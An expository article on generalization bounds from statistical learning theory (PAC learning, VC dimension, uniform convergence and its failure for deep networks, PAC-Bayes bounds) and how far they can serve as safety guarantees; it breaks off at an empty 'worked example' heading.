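# Generalization Bounds from Statistical Learning Theory as Safety Guarantees

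## What a generalization bound asserts: PAC learning and VC dimension

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how often a learned model will err on new data, given how it did on a sample. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when and how reliably a rule can be inferred from examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the field's founding result in 1968 and published it in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) later supplied the definition of learning now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

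Generalization bounds matter for safety because nobody can check a system on every input it will receive. An engineer who claims that a car's camera software seldom overlooks a pedestrian is inferring how it will perform on new images from how it performed on images that people have checked. A generalization bound is a proof that this inference is sound under stated conditions, and it puts a numerical limit on a specific quantity. How much assurance the limit gives depends on the conditions and the quantity.

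### The setting

*Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, a set of lectures by Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, introduces the subject with the example of detecting pedestrians. Each input x is an image, and its label y is 1 if the image contains a pedestrian and 0 if not. A model h is a rule that assigns a label to every input. The learning algorithm picks its model from a hypothesis class H, for instance all the settings of the weights of one neural network. A loss function scores each prediction. The usual choice for yes-or-no questions is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

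The theory assumes that examples are drawn from a probability distribution D over pairs of input and label. We can think of D as the mix of scenes, in their true proportions, that the cameras will record on the road. The risk R(h) of a model h is its expected loss on a fresh pair from D, so with 0–1 loss it is the model's error rate in use. Because D is unknown, the engineer can compute only the empirical risk R̂(h), the average loss on a sample of n labeled examples. The generalization gap is R(h) − R̂(h), where R̂(h) is computed on the training sample.

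The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption connects the sample to D. Under this assumption, all examples, in the sample and in use, come independently from one distribution. Independence is why a larger sample carries more information. Ten thousand frames from one afternoon's drive largely repeat each other, so entering them in the formulas below as ten thousand independent examples would give far too favorable a result. The single distribution makes past frequencies relevant to future ones. Gerchinovitz and colleagues call these assumptions strong. Statisticians have proved versions for weakly dependent data and for some kinds of change in the distribution, but every such result needs some other assumption in their place.

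### One model, fixed in advance

Take a model that the engineers settled on before they looked at the sample. Each example is then a toss of the same weighted coin, which comes up "error" with probability R(h), and estimating the risk is the same task as estimating the share of defective items in a warehouse from a random selection. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the observed share can stray from the true one:

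P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives a sufficient sample size, n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ln is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,060 examples. If the model mislabels 2% of them, its risk is at most 7%, unless the sample was one of the unrepresentative ones, which have a total probability of at most 1%.

Here ε is the accuracy, the error in the estimate that one is prepared to accept, and δ is the confidence parameter, the probability over the draw of the sample that the bound fails to hold. Halving ε quadruples n, but cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises n only from 1,060 to about 2,900, because n depends on δ only through a logarithm. The formula does not depend on the number of possible images or the internal complexity of the model.

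### Choosing the model after seeing the data

This argument fails for a trained model, because the learning algorithm selects the model for its fit to the training examples. An extreme case is a lookup table that stores the label of every training image and outputs 0 for all others. Its empirical risk is zero regardless of its risk.

A less artificial-looking case shows how large the effect can get. Suppose a class contains 2^1000 models, about as many as there are computer files of 125 bytes, and each model's label for each possible image was chosen by a fair coin toss. Every model then has a risk of about 50%, and testing any single one on 1,060 examples would make this clear. But with so many models, the luckiest will typically make only seven or eight mistakes on those examples. An algorithm that returns the best-fitting model would therefore return one with an empirical risk below 1%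 and a risk of about 50%.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each model separately, but the engineer now wants to apply it to a model that depends on the data. Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe this as a multiple-testing problem, because each model has its own small set of misleading samples, and together these sets may cover most of the samples one could draw.

The repair is the union bound, the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If the class contains K models, the chance that the sample misleads about any of them is at most 2K exp(−2nε²). Setting this to δ gives

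n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk is within ε of the risk for every model in the class at once. This property is called uniform convergence. Because it covers every model, it covers the one the algorithm returns, however the algorithm chooses it.

For K = 2^1000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 1001 × 0.693 + 4.605, or about 698.4, and dividing by 0.005 gives about 140,000 examples. That is 132 times what a single model requires, a small factor for a class this large. Each extra bit in a model's description doubles K and adds about 139 examples. The union bound is nearly tight in this case, because on 140,000 examples the luckiest of the coin-tossing models would still mislabel about 45%, and the gap from its true error of 50% is almost exactly the permitted 0.05.

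In uniform convergence, "for every model" falls inside the probability, so a single sample must, with high probability, be representative for all models in the class at once. Moving the phrase outside gives the weaker statement that, for every model, a sample is probably representative. This is just Hoeffding's inequality, and it holds for any class, including the class of all lookup tables.

### PAC learnability

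A class H is PAC learnable if some learning algorithm and some function n(ε, δ) meet the following condition for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution over inputs, and every labeling rule in H. Given at least n(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples drawn from that distribution and labeled by that rule, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose risk is at most ε. The smallest such function n is the sample complexity of the class.

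This version is called realizable because it assumes that some model in H labels everything correctly. A model with risk above ε labels n independent examples all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than exp(−εn). If the class is finite, the union bound shows that the probability that any such model makes no mistakes on the sample is at most K exp(−εn), so n ≥ ln(K/δ)/ε examples suffice for an algorithm that returns a model without training errors. For the class of 2^1000 models that is about 14,000 examples, a tenth of the earlier figure. Fewer examples are needed because the denominator is ε instead of ε². One mistake is enough to rule out a model, whereas estimating an error rate to within ε takes many more observations.

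Few real problems are realizable, because labels contain mistakes and two identical images may deserve different labels. The agnostic version of PAC learning drops the realizability assumption, lets D be any distribution over inputs and labels together, and replaces the target "risk at most ε" with "risk at most ε above that of the best model in H". A guarantee of this form follows from uniform convergence. If every model's empirical risk is within ε of its risk, then the model with the lowest empirical risk has a risk at most ε above its empirical risk. That empirical risk is no higher than the best model's, which is at most ε above the best model's risk. The excess risk is therefore at most 2ε. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 for the class of 2^1000 models therefore requires ε = 0.025, which raises the sample size to about 560,000.

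Valiant's original definition differs from the modern one. He required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, and he used a single parameter h, with 1/h bounding both the error and the probability of failure. He also allowed only one-sided errors: the learned program must never output "yes" outside the concept, but it may miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. The polynomial-time requirement is highly restrictive. Valiant pointed out that, if good ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable in his sense, because learning them would amount to breaking the cipher. Later work mostly treats sample size and computation separately, first determining how many examples suffice when computation is unlimited.

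The definition contains three different kinds of claim. "For every distribution" covers the worst case, so the engineer can compute the sample size without knowing anything about the roads. "With probability at least 1 − δ" refers only to the draw of the training sample. In practice, as Gerchinovitz and colleagues put it, one sees a single sample and bets that it is not among the problematic ones. δ is often mistaken for the chance that the model errs on the next image. "Risk at most ε" limits the average error over inputs, regardless of where the errors occur. If 4% of the images show the road at night, a detector that fails on all of them and on no others has a risk of 0.04, which meets the target ε = 0.05.

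Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose the marbles are of S types, in unknown proportions, and the goal is to draw a sample that includes the types of at least 99% of the marbles. He proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws suffice, with h = 100 for a 1% error and a 1% chance of failure. For ten types this is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. The types missing from the sample are mostly the rare ones. The guarantee still holds if the sample lacks a type that makes up one marble in a million, as it almost certainly will.

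### Shattering and VC dimension

Counting models works only for finite classes. Even the simple rule "x is below the threshold a" has infinitely many versions, one for each a, and a union bound over infinitely many models is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways a class can label a given sample, treating models that assign the same labels as interchangeable. Thresholds can label n distinct points on a line in only n + 1 ways.

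They defined the growth function G(n) as the largest number of different labelings that the class produces on any n points, and proved

P( some model's gap exceeds ε ) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8), for n ≥ 2/ε²

The proof first replaces the unknown risk with the error rate on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. The combined 2n points have at most G(2n) distinct labelings, so the union bound applies again. For each labeling, the proof then bounds the probability that a random split of the 2n points into halves puts many more errors in one half than in the other. Although the class of threshold classifiers is infinite, the inequality requires a finite number of examples, about 56,000 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, even with its crude constants.

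Whether the bound shrinks toward zero as n increases depends on how fast G grows. A class shatters a set of n points if its models produce all 2^n possible labelings of them. The VC dimension (for Vapnik–Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either G(n) equals 2^n for every n, or it stays below a fixed power of n plus one. In the second case, the exponential factor in the bound eventually shrinks faster than G grows, so the bound approaches zero.

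Intervals on a line, where a model labels a point 1 if it falls inside the interval, have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither, but given three, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Half-planes, where a straight line divides the plane and one side gets the label 1, have VC dimension 3. Any three points that do not lie on a line can receive all eight labelings, but no four points can receive all sixteen, as Tang (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Machine Learning*. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them, and if the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In p dimensions, half-spaces have VC dimension p + 1.

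In these examples the VC dimension is close to the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not always the case. Rules that label a number by the sign of a sine wave have one parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension. A finite class of K models has a VC dimension of at most log₂ K, because shattering d points takes 2^d different models. The class of 2^1000 models therefore has a VC dimension of at most 1,000.

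### The fundamental theorem and the sample size it gives

For yes-or-no classification with 0–1 loss, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved this in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, under a mild technical condition on the class. Finite VC dimension is also equivalent to agnostic learnability and to uniform convergence, and textbooks call these equivalences the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. They don't all extend to more general losses, where learning is sometimes possible even though uniform convergence fails.

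For the realizable case Blumer and colleagues give explicit numbers. If the VC dimension is d, then any algorithm that returns a model from the class without training errors succeeds with

n ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this comes to the following.

| Class | VC dimension | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals on a line | 2 | 2,568 |
| Half-planes | 3 | 3,851 |
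| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | 5,135 |
| Unions of at most 10 intervals | 20 | about 25,700 |
| Half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions | 1,001 | about 1.28 million |
| All finite unions of intervals | infinite | none |

These sample sizes are sufficient but sometimes larger than necessary. For rectangles, Blumer and colleagues give a direct argument, using the example of learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights. The algorithm returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so all its errors fall in the margin between the two. The argument places four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each with probability ε/4. If the sample has a point in every strip, the margin has probability at most ε. A given strip contains no sample point with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n, so by a union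 bound over the four strips, n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the ε and δ used in the table, that is 480 examples, less than a tenth of the table's figure.

Whether counting models or using the VC dimension gives a smaller sample size depends on the class. There are roughly 2^(n²) distinct linear separators on n yes-or-no attributes, so counting them gives a sample size that grows with n². Their VC dimension is at most n + 1, which gives nearly linear growth. For a class of 2^1000 models whose VC dimension is 1,000, the maximum for a class of that size, counting requires 14,000 examples and the VC formula above requires almost 1.3 million.

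The upper bound's dependence on d, ε and δ is nearly tight. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε examples, which matches the upper bound except for a factor of ln(1/ε) on the second term. In the agnostic case, the upper and lower bounds are both on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². These lower bounds hold for every algorithm, but they concern the worst distribution, and far fewer examples may be enough on an easier one.

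### What "distribution-free" covers

These guarantees are called distribution-free because they hold for every distribution D. Skalse (2023) clarifies in *VC Theory Overview*, an introduction for AI alignment researchers, that the model must still be used on the same D that the examples came from. The engineer can apply the bound without knowing what the roads look like, as long as they don't change after the examples are collected.

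Requiring a bound to hold for every distribution also has a drawback, because the sample size must then be large enough for the worst one. If D puts all its weight on a single input, one example is enough to learn any class, and Skalse mentions less trivial classes that are learnable when inputs are uniformly distributed but not in general. Besides the distribution-free condition on G(n), Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in their paper that uniform convergence holds under a particular D if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of distinct labelings, divided by n, tends to zero. A class with infinite VC dimension can meet this condition. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, reports that Benedek and Itai proved a corresponding characterization of learnability for a fixed distribution. Using such results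 requires some knowledge of D from a source other than the bound.

The remaining assumption is the hypothesis class itself, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows why it is necessary. In Tang's version, there are 2m possible inputs and m examples. For any learning algorithm, some distribution and some labeling rule with zero risk lead the algorithm, with probability at least 1/10, to return a model with risk at least 1/10. To see why, suppose all inputs are equally likely. The algorithm sees the labels of at most half of them, and every labeling of the rest is consistent with what it has seen. Whatever label it assigns to an unseen input, half of the possible rules disagree. Its risk averaged over all the rules is therefore at least 1/4, and for some rule the risk must be at least as high as this average.

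A class that shatters 2m points contains every rule used in this argument. If its VC dimension is infinite, it shatters some set of 2m points for every m, so no sample size is enough for PAC learning. This proves one direction of the fundamental theorem.

A guarantee therefore requires excluding some labeling rules before seeing any data, and that exclusion may be mistaken. Tang splits the risk of a learned model into the approximation error, which is the risk of the best model in H, and the estimation error, which is the learned model's excess risk over that best model. The agnostic guarantee limits only the estimation error. If the best model in H overlooks a third of all pedestrians, an algorithm that returns a model nearly as good still satisfies the guarantee. Uniform convergence is more useful to an engineer in that situation because it bounds the risk itself by the observed training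 error plus ε, and a poor class produces a high training error.

Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error and raises the number of examples that the bound requires. Large neural networks form very large classes and can often fit their training data perfectly. Gerchinovitz and colleagues note that in many practical cases the VC bound on these networks' error rate is larger than 1.

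## Why classical bounds are vacuous for large neural networks

A bound is vacuous if it is no tighter than what we know without data, such as the fact that an error rate is at most 1. The VC bound is vacuous for large neural networks, even those that work well.

Suppose the pedestrian detector is a neural network with ten million weights, trained on 50,000 labeled images. Such a network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units and applies a fixed function to the result, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The arrangement of units determines the hypothesis class, and each setting of the weights is one model in that class.

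### The VC bound in numbers

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that a ReLU network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of at most on the order of W L log W, and that some networks come close to this limit. They proved the second part by constructing such a network. With 18 layers and ten million weights, their design has a VC dimension of at least about 30 million. Nearly every weight stores three binary digits. The input selects a weight and a digit position, and the later layers extract that digit and output it as the label. The digits can therefore be chosen to produce any labeling of the roughly 30 million possible selections.

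The inequality of Vapnik and Chervonenkis limits the probability that some model's gap exceeds ε to 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8). Here 2n is 100,000, and because the class shatters some set of that size, G(2n) is 2^100,000. Setting the bound equal to δ = 0.01 and solving for ε gives

ε = √( 8 (100,000 ln 2 + ln 400) / 50,000 ) ≈ 3.33

A guarantee that the risk is within 3.33 of the training error is vacuous. For this network, ε stays at about 3.33 until the sample reaches 15 million images, because n cancels out of the formula as long as the class shatters 2n points. The realizable-case formula of Blumer and colleagues requires about 38.5 billion images to bring the risk down to 5%.

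An ordinary network may have a smaller VC dimension than this contrived one, but the engineer can only use a proven upper bound. For a plain 18-layer network with ten million weights spread evenly over the layers, the explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives an upper bound of more than two billion.

Better constants would not make the bound useful either. Skalse quotes a lower limit of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the target error. For d = 30 million and ε = 0.05, this is about 19 million images. With fewer, every learning algorithm can miss the target error on some distribution and some labeling rule in the class. With only 50,000 images, and inputs spread evenly over the 30 million shattered points, the no-free-lunch argument gives an average risk of at least 49.9% over all labelings. Skalse therefore argues that VC theory does apply to neural networks,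 contrary to the common conclusion. The theorem holds for them, but it has to cover labeling rules that a network could express and that nobody expects to meet on a road.

Rademacher complexity is a finer measure of a class, because it depends on the actual sample's inputs instead of the worst possible set. Let the models output +1 or −1, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be fair coin tosses with the same two values. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H is the average, over the coin tosses, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) over all models h in H. It measures how well the class can fit random labels. It is 0 for a single fixed model and 1 for a class that can match every pattern of labels on the sample. The class of 2^1000 coin-tossing models from the previous section has a complexity of about 0.1 on 140,000 examples, since the model that best fits the random labels still gets 45% of them wrong.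 With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's risk is at most its empirical risk plus this complexity plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The last term is only 0.02 for 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, so the bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk depends mainly on how well the class fits random labels.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tried this on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images, with a random one. Then they trained standard networks on it with the same settings as for the true labels. The results below are for training without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

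| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error was still zero, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of any n distinct points in d dimensions. For 50,000 images of 3,072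 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights.

The small Inception network had a generalization gap of 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with true ones. The class, the images, the sample size and the training procedure were the same in both runs. A bound that depends only on these must be the same for both runs, and it must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain the gap of 14. This rules out explanations based on the class alone, whether they measure it by VC dimension or by Rademacher complexity, and explanations based on uniform stability, a property of the learning algorithm that does not depend on the labels. The argument does not apply to bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular model that training found.

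Regularization means deliberate measures, such as a penalty on large weights, that are meant to confine training to a small part of the class. Zhang and colleagues found that it helps networks generalize but isn't decisive. Without it, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With two common regularizers on, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels, although the small AlexNet failed to fit them under a weight penalty. Researchers therefore turned to the training method itself. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss on a few examples at a time, and it may tend to reach well-behaved models among the many that fit the data.

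### Norm and margin bounds

If gradient descent favors models with small weights, a bound could count only the models with weights of that size. The margin of an example is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other. The size of the weights limits how fast the scores can change with the input, so a network with small weights and wide margins cannot have a very intricate boundary between its labels. The resulting bounds have the form

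risk ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + C · (size of the weights) / (γ√n)

where C depends on the network's shape and the size of the inputs. In a typical version, the size of the weights is a product over the layers of the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input, multiplied by the distance the weights moved during training. Unlike the VC dimension, this quantity can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random ones.

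Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that classical generalization bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on increasing numbers of handwritten digits, n, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, but the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the data therefore cuts the test error by about a quarter but raises the bounds by at least 60%. Since the norms and bounds grew as the error fell, they are unlikely to explain why it fell. The growth is not universal, however, because the bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

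### An example in which uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of class could fix the bounds, and constructed a case in which no choice can. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is a noise vector of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D and unrelated to the label, where D is much larger than n. The learner is a linear classifier that starts from zero and takes one gradient step for each example. After training, its weights are 2nu on the first part and, on the second, the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

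On a new input, the first part contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output. The noise adds a random term with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is negligible if D is large enough, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the weights also contain a copy of that example's noise vector, which adds about 32y and brings the total to about 36y. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the total becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier misclassifies every one of these examples.

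Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as probable as the original. Uniform convergence allows us to discard a set of samples with total probability δ, but the bound must hold on every remaining sample for every model in the class. The smallest class we can use contains only the models that the learner outputs on the remaining samples. If δ is at most 1/4, the probability that we discard a sample or its reversal is at most 1/2, so both samples remain in some pairs. The model trained on one sample in such a pair has a risk of at most ε, but its empirical risk on the other sample is 1. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε, even though the learner's actual generalization gap is at most ε.

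The proof assumes that the number of noise dimensions grows somewhat faster than the sample size and that training uses no explicit regularization. Uniform convergence might still work with regularization. The proof also assumes a two-sided bound, which limits the absolute difference between risk and empirical risk. An engineer worries only about a risk that is higher than the training error suggests, but the example relies on the opposite discrepancy, where a good model has very high error on an unlucky sample. The argument would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make existing proof techniques one-sided.

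They also reproduced the effect in a trained network, by experiment rather than proof. The inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each label identified the input's sphere. A two-layer ReLU network had a low test error that fell with more data, yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that gradient descent generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small irregularities around the training points. These irregularities rarely affect predictions on test inputs, but they prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound.

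This does not contradict the fundamental theorem, by which uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability concerns every distribution, so uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

### Uniform convergence for a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the technique can still do most of the work if one applies it to a different model. Let h be the trained model and Q a surrogate, a slightly altered version that depends less on the details of the sample. On average over samples,

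R(h) − R̂(h) = [R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h)]

The middle bracket is the surrogate's own generalization gap, which uniform convergence may be able to bound. The outer brackets measure how much the surrogate differs from h in risk and in training error, and bounding them requires a separate argument.

Their simplest example resembles the reversed-noise construction. Inputs are strings of bits, and the learner labels everything correctly except the exact opposites of its training inputs, with every bit flipped. Its risk is tiny, but uniform convergence fails because the learner mislabels every string in a sample made of those opposites. They build the surrogate by redrawing the first k bits of each training input at random. For 50,000 examples of 1,000 bits, their formula gives a vacuous bound at k = 20, but it bounds the expected gap by 0.24% at k = 30, which discards only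 3% of the information in each input.

Negrea and colleagues treated linear regression with more features than examples in the same way, using a surrogate fitted to the training data with the label noise removed. Here the outer brackets don't shrink to zero with more data, so uniform convergence accounts for only part of the result. An early version also claimed slightly weaker conditions than the proof supported, and the corrected theorem essentially matches an existing one. The reply shows that uniform convergence can fail for h and still be useful for analyzing h. In both examples, however, they knew the distribution and could design the surrogate around it. An engineer with a trained detector has no noise-free labels to fit and no formula for the distribution of road scenes.

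### Complexity measures as predictors

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly by their generalization gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested whether more than 40 measures do this. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss, one for each combination of three values for seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, −1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if there is no relation. Because a measure can score well just by tracking one influential setting, they also computed an average over comparisons in which only one setting varied.

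| Measure | Rank correlation, all networks | Average, one setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral norm and margin bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

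The VC dimension ranked networks in the wrong direction because larger networks had smaller generalization gaps. The spectral bound did even worse. The path norm, which combines the products of weights along every path from input to output, had a moderate positive correlation with the gap. Sharpness, which reflects how small a change to the weights is enough to damage the fit to the training data, did best. It is related to the PAC-Bayes bounds in the next section.

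*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticizes the use of averages to evaluate generalization measures, because a measure that is usually right can be consistently wrong under particular conditions. Each of 24 measures had at least one experimental environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not revived the classical bounds. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that many measures computed from trained weights are fragile. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on images of clothing. At the smallest sample size, switching from one common variant of gradient descent to another, Adam, lowered the path norm from around 100,000 to around 0.1, and cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it again to 100,000 or more. The test error barely changed. So the path norm, which had a respectable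 correlation in the earlier comparison, can vary a millionfold for reasons that have little to do with generalization. One widely used PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly identical values for three datasets of very different difficulty.

Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should respond to the choice of training method when that choice changes the model's predictions. Their best evidence against existing measures comes from networks with normalization layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights. They prove that two training schedules for such a network can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights of one grow far larger. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights then assigns different values to the same function. They recommend treating such measures as diagnostics rather than tight certificates. They also cite a 2023 result by Gastpar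 and colleagues that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with many more weights than training examples.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to the explanations that have replaced the classical theory. Many of these hold that gradient descent picks the simplest of the models that fit the data, and that simple models generalize. In VC theory, "simple" describes a class of models, and a theorem connects a class's simplicity to a small generalization gap. The newer explanations apply the word to a single model with small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to generalization, so using the same word hides an assumption about the data. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, some of which are not vacuous for neural networks, do depend on the complexity of each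 model, but only relative to a preference among models that the analyst fixes before seeing the data.

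## PAC-Bayes bounds: priors, posteriors and certified networks

The complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on which models the analyst favored in advance, whereas a uniform convergence bound uses the same term for the whole class. David McAllester published an early version of the PAC-Bayes approach in 1999. In 2017 it produced the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with more weights than training examples.

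### Prior, posterior and the Gibbs predictor

The analyst expresses the preference as a prior P, a probability distribution over the models in the hypothesis class. For a neural network, P is usually a Gaussian over the weights. The posterior Q is a second distribution over the same models and may depend on the data in any way. It is typically a narrower Gaussian centered near the trained weights.

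The bound applies to the Gibbs predictor, which draws a new model from Q for every input and outputs that model's prediction. Its risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over models h drawn from Q, and its empirical risk R̂(Q) is the average of R̂(h). A Gibbs version of the pedestrian detector would add new noise to its weights for each image, so it might label the same image differently if it processed it twice.

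The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q and P are equal, and large if Q gives high probability to models that are very improbable under P. If Q is P restricted to some region of the weights, the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the region's probability under P. A divergence of 5,000 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, then corresponds to a region with prior probability e^−5000.

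In PAC-Bayes bounds, the prior P is only a reference distribution and the posterior is unrestricted, as Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. The names come from Bayesian statistics, where the prior expresses a belief and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, but PAC-Bayes requires neither. The bound holds even if the prior is implausible, though a poor choice makes the divergence larger and the bound looser. The analyst only has to fix P without using the data that enter the bound.

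### The theorem and its proof

In its current form, McAllester's bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Because the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, the analyst can search for the Q that gives the lowest bound. The earlier union bound is nearly a special case. If P gives equal probability to K models and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln K. For the class of 2^1000 models, ln K is 693 nats. With 140,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is then 0.05, as before.

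John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a tighter version in 2001, and Andreas Maurer later improved its dependence on n. It uses the divergence between two coins with error probabilities p and q,

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and states that, with the same probability and again for every Q,

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The bound on the risk is the largest value of R(Q) that satisfies the inequality, found by numerical search. McAllester's form follows from the inequality because kl(p‖q) is at least 2(q − p)².

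The proof starts with a single fixed model h. Maurer showed that exp(n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))) averages at most 2√n over samples. If we also average over models drawn from P, the result is still at most 2√n, because P does not depend on the sample, so we can take the two averages in either order. This is the only step that requires the prior to be independent of the data. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the average of the exponential over P is at most 2√n/δ.

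The next step, called a change of measure, carries this result from P to Q. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, identify as the basis of such proofs. For any function f of the model, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Taking f = n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) gives

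average over Q of n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)

Since kl is convex, its value at the averages R̂(Q) and R(Q) is at most its average value, and dividing by n completes the proof. The argument holds for any loss between 0 and 1, not only labeling error, so researchers can also apply the theorem to robot controllers.

### A worked example

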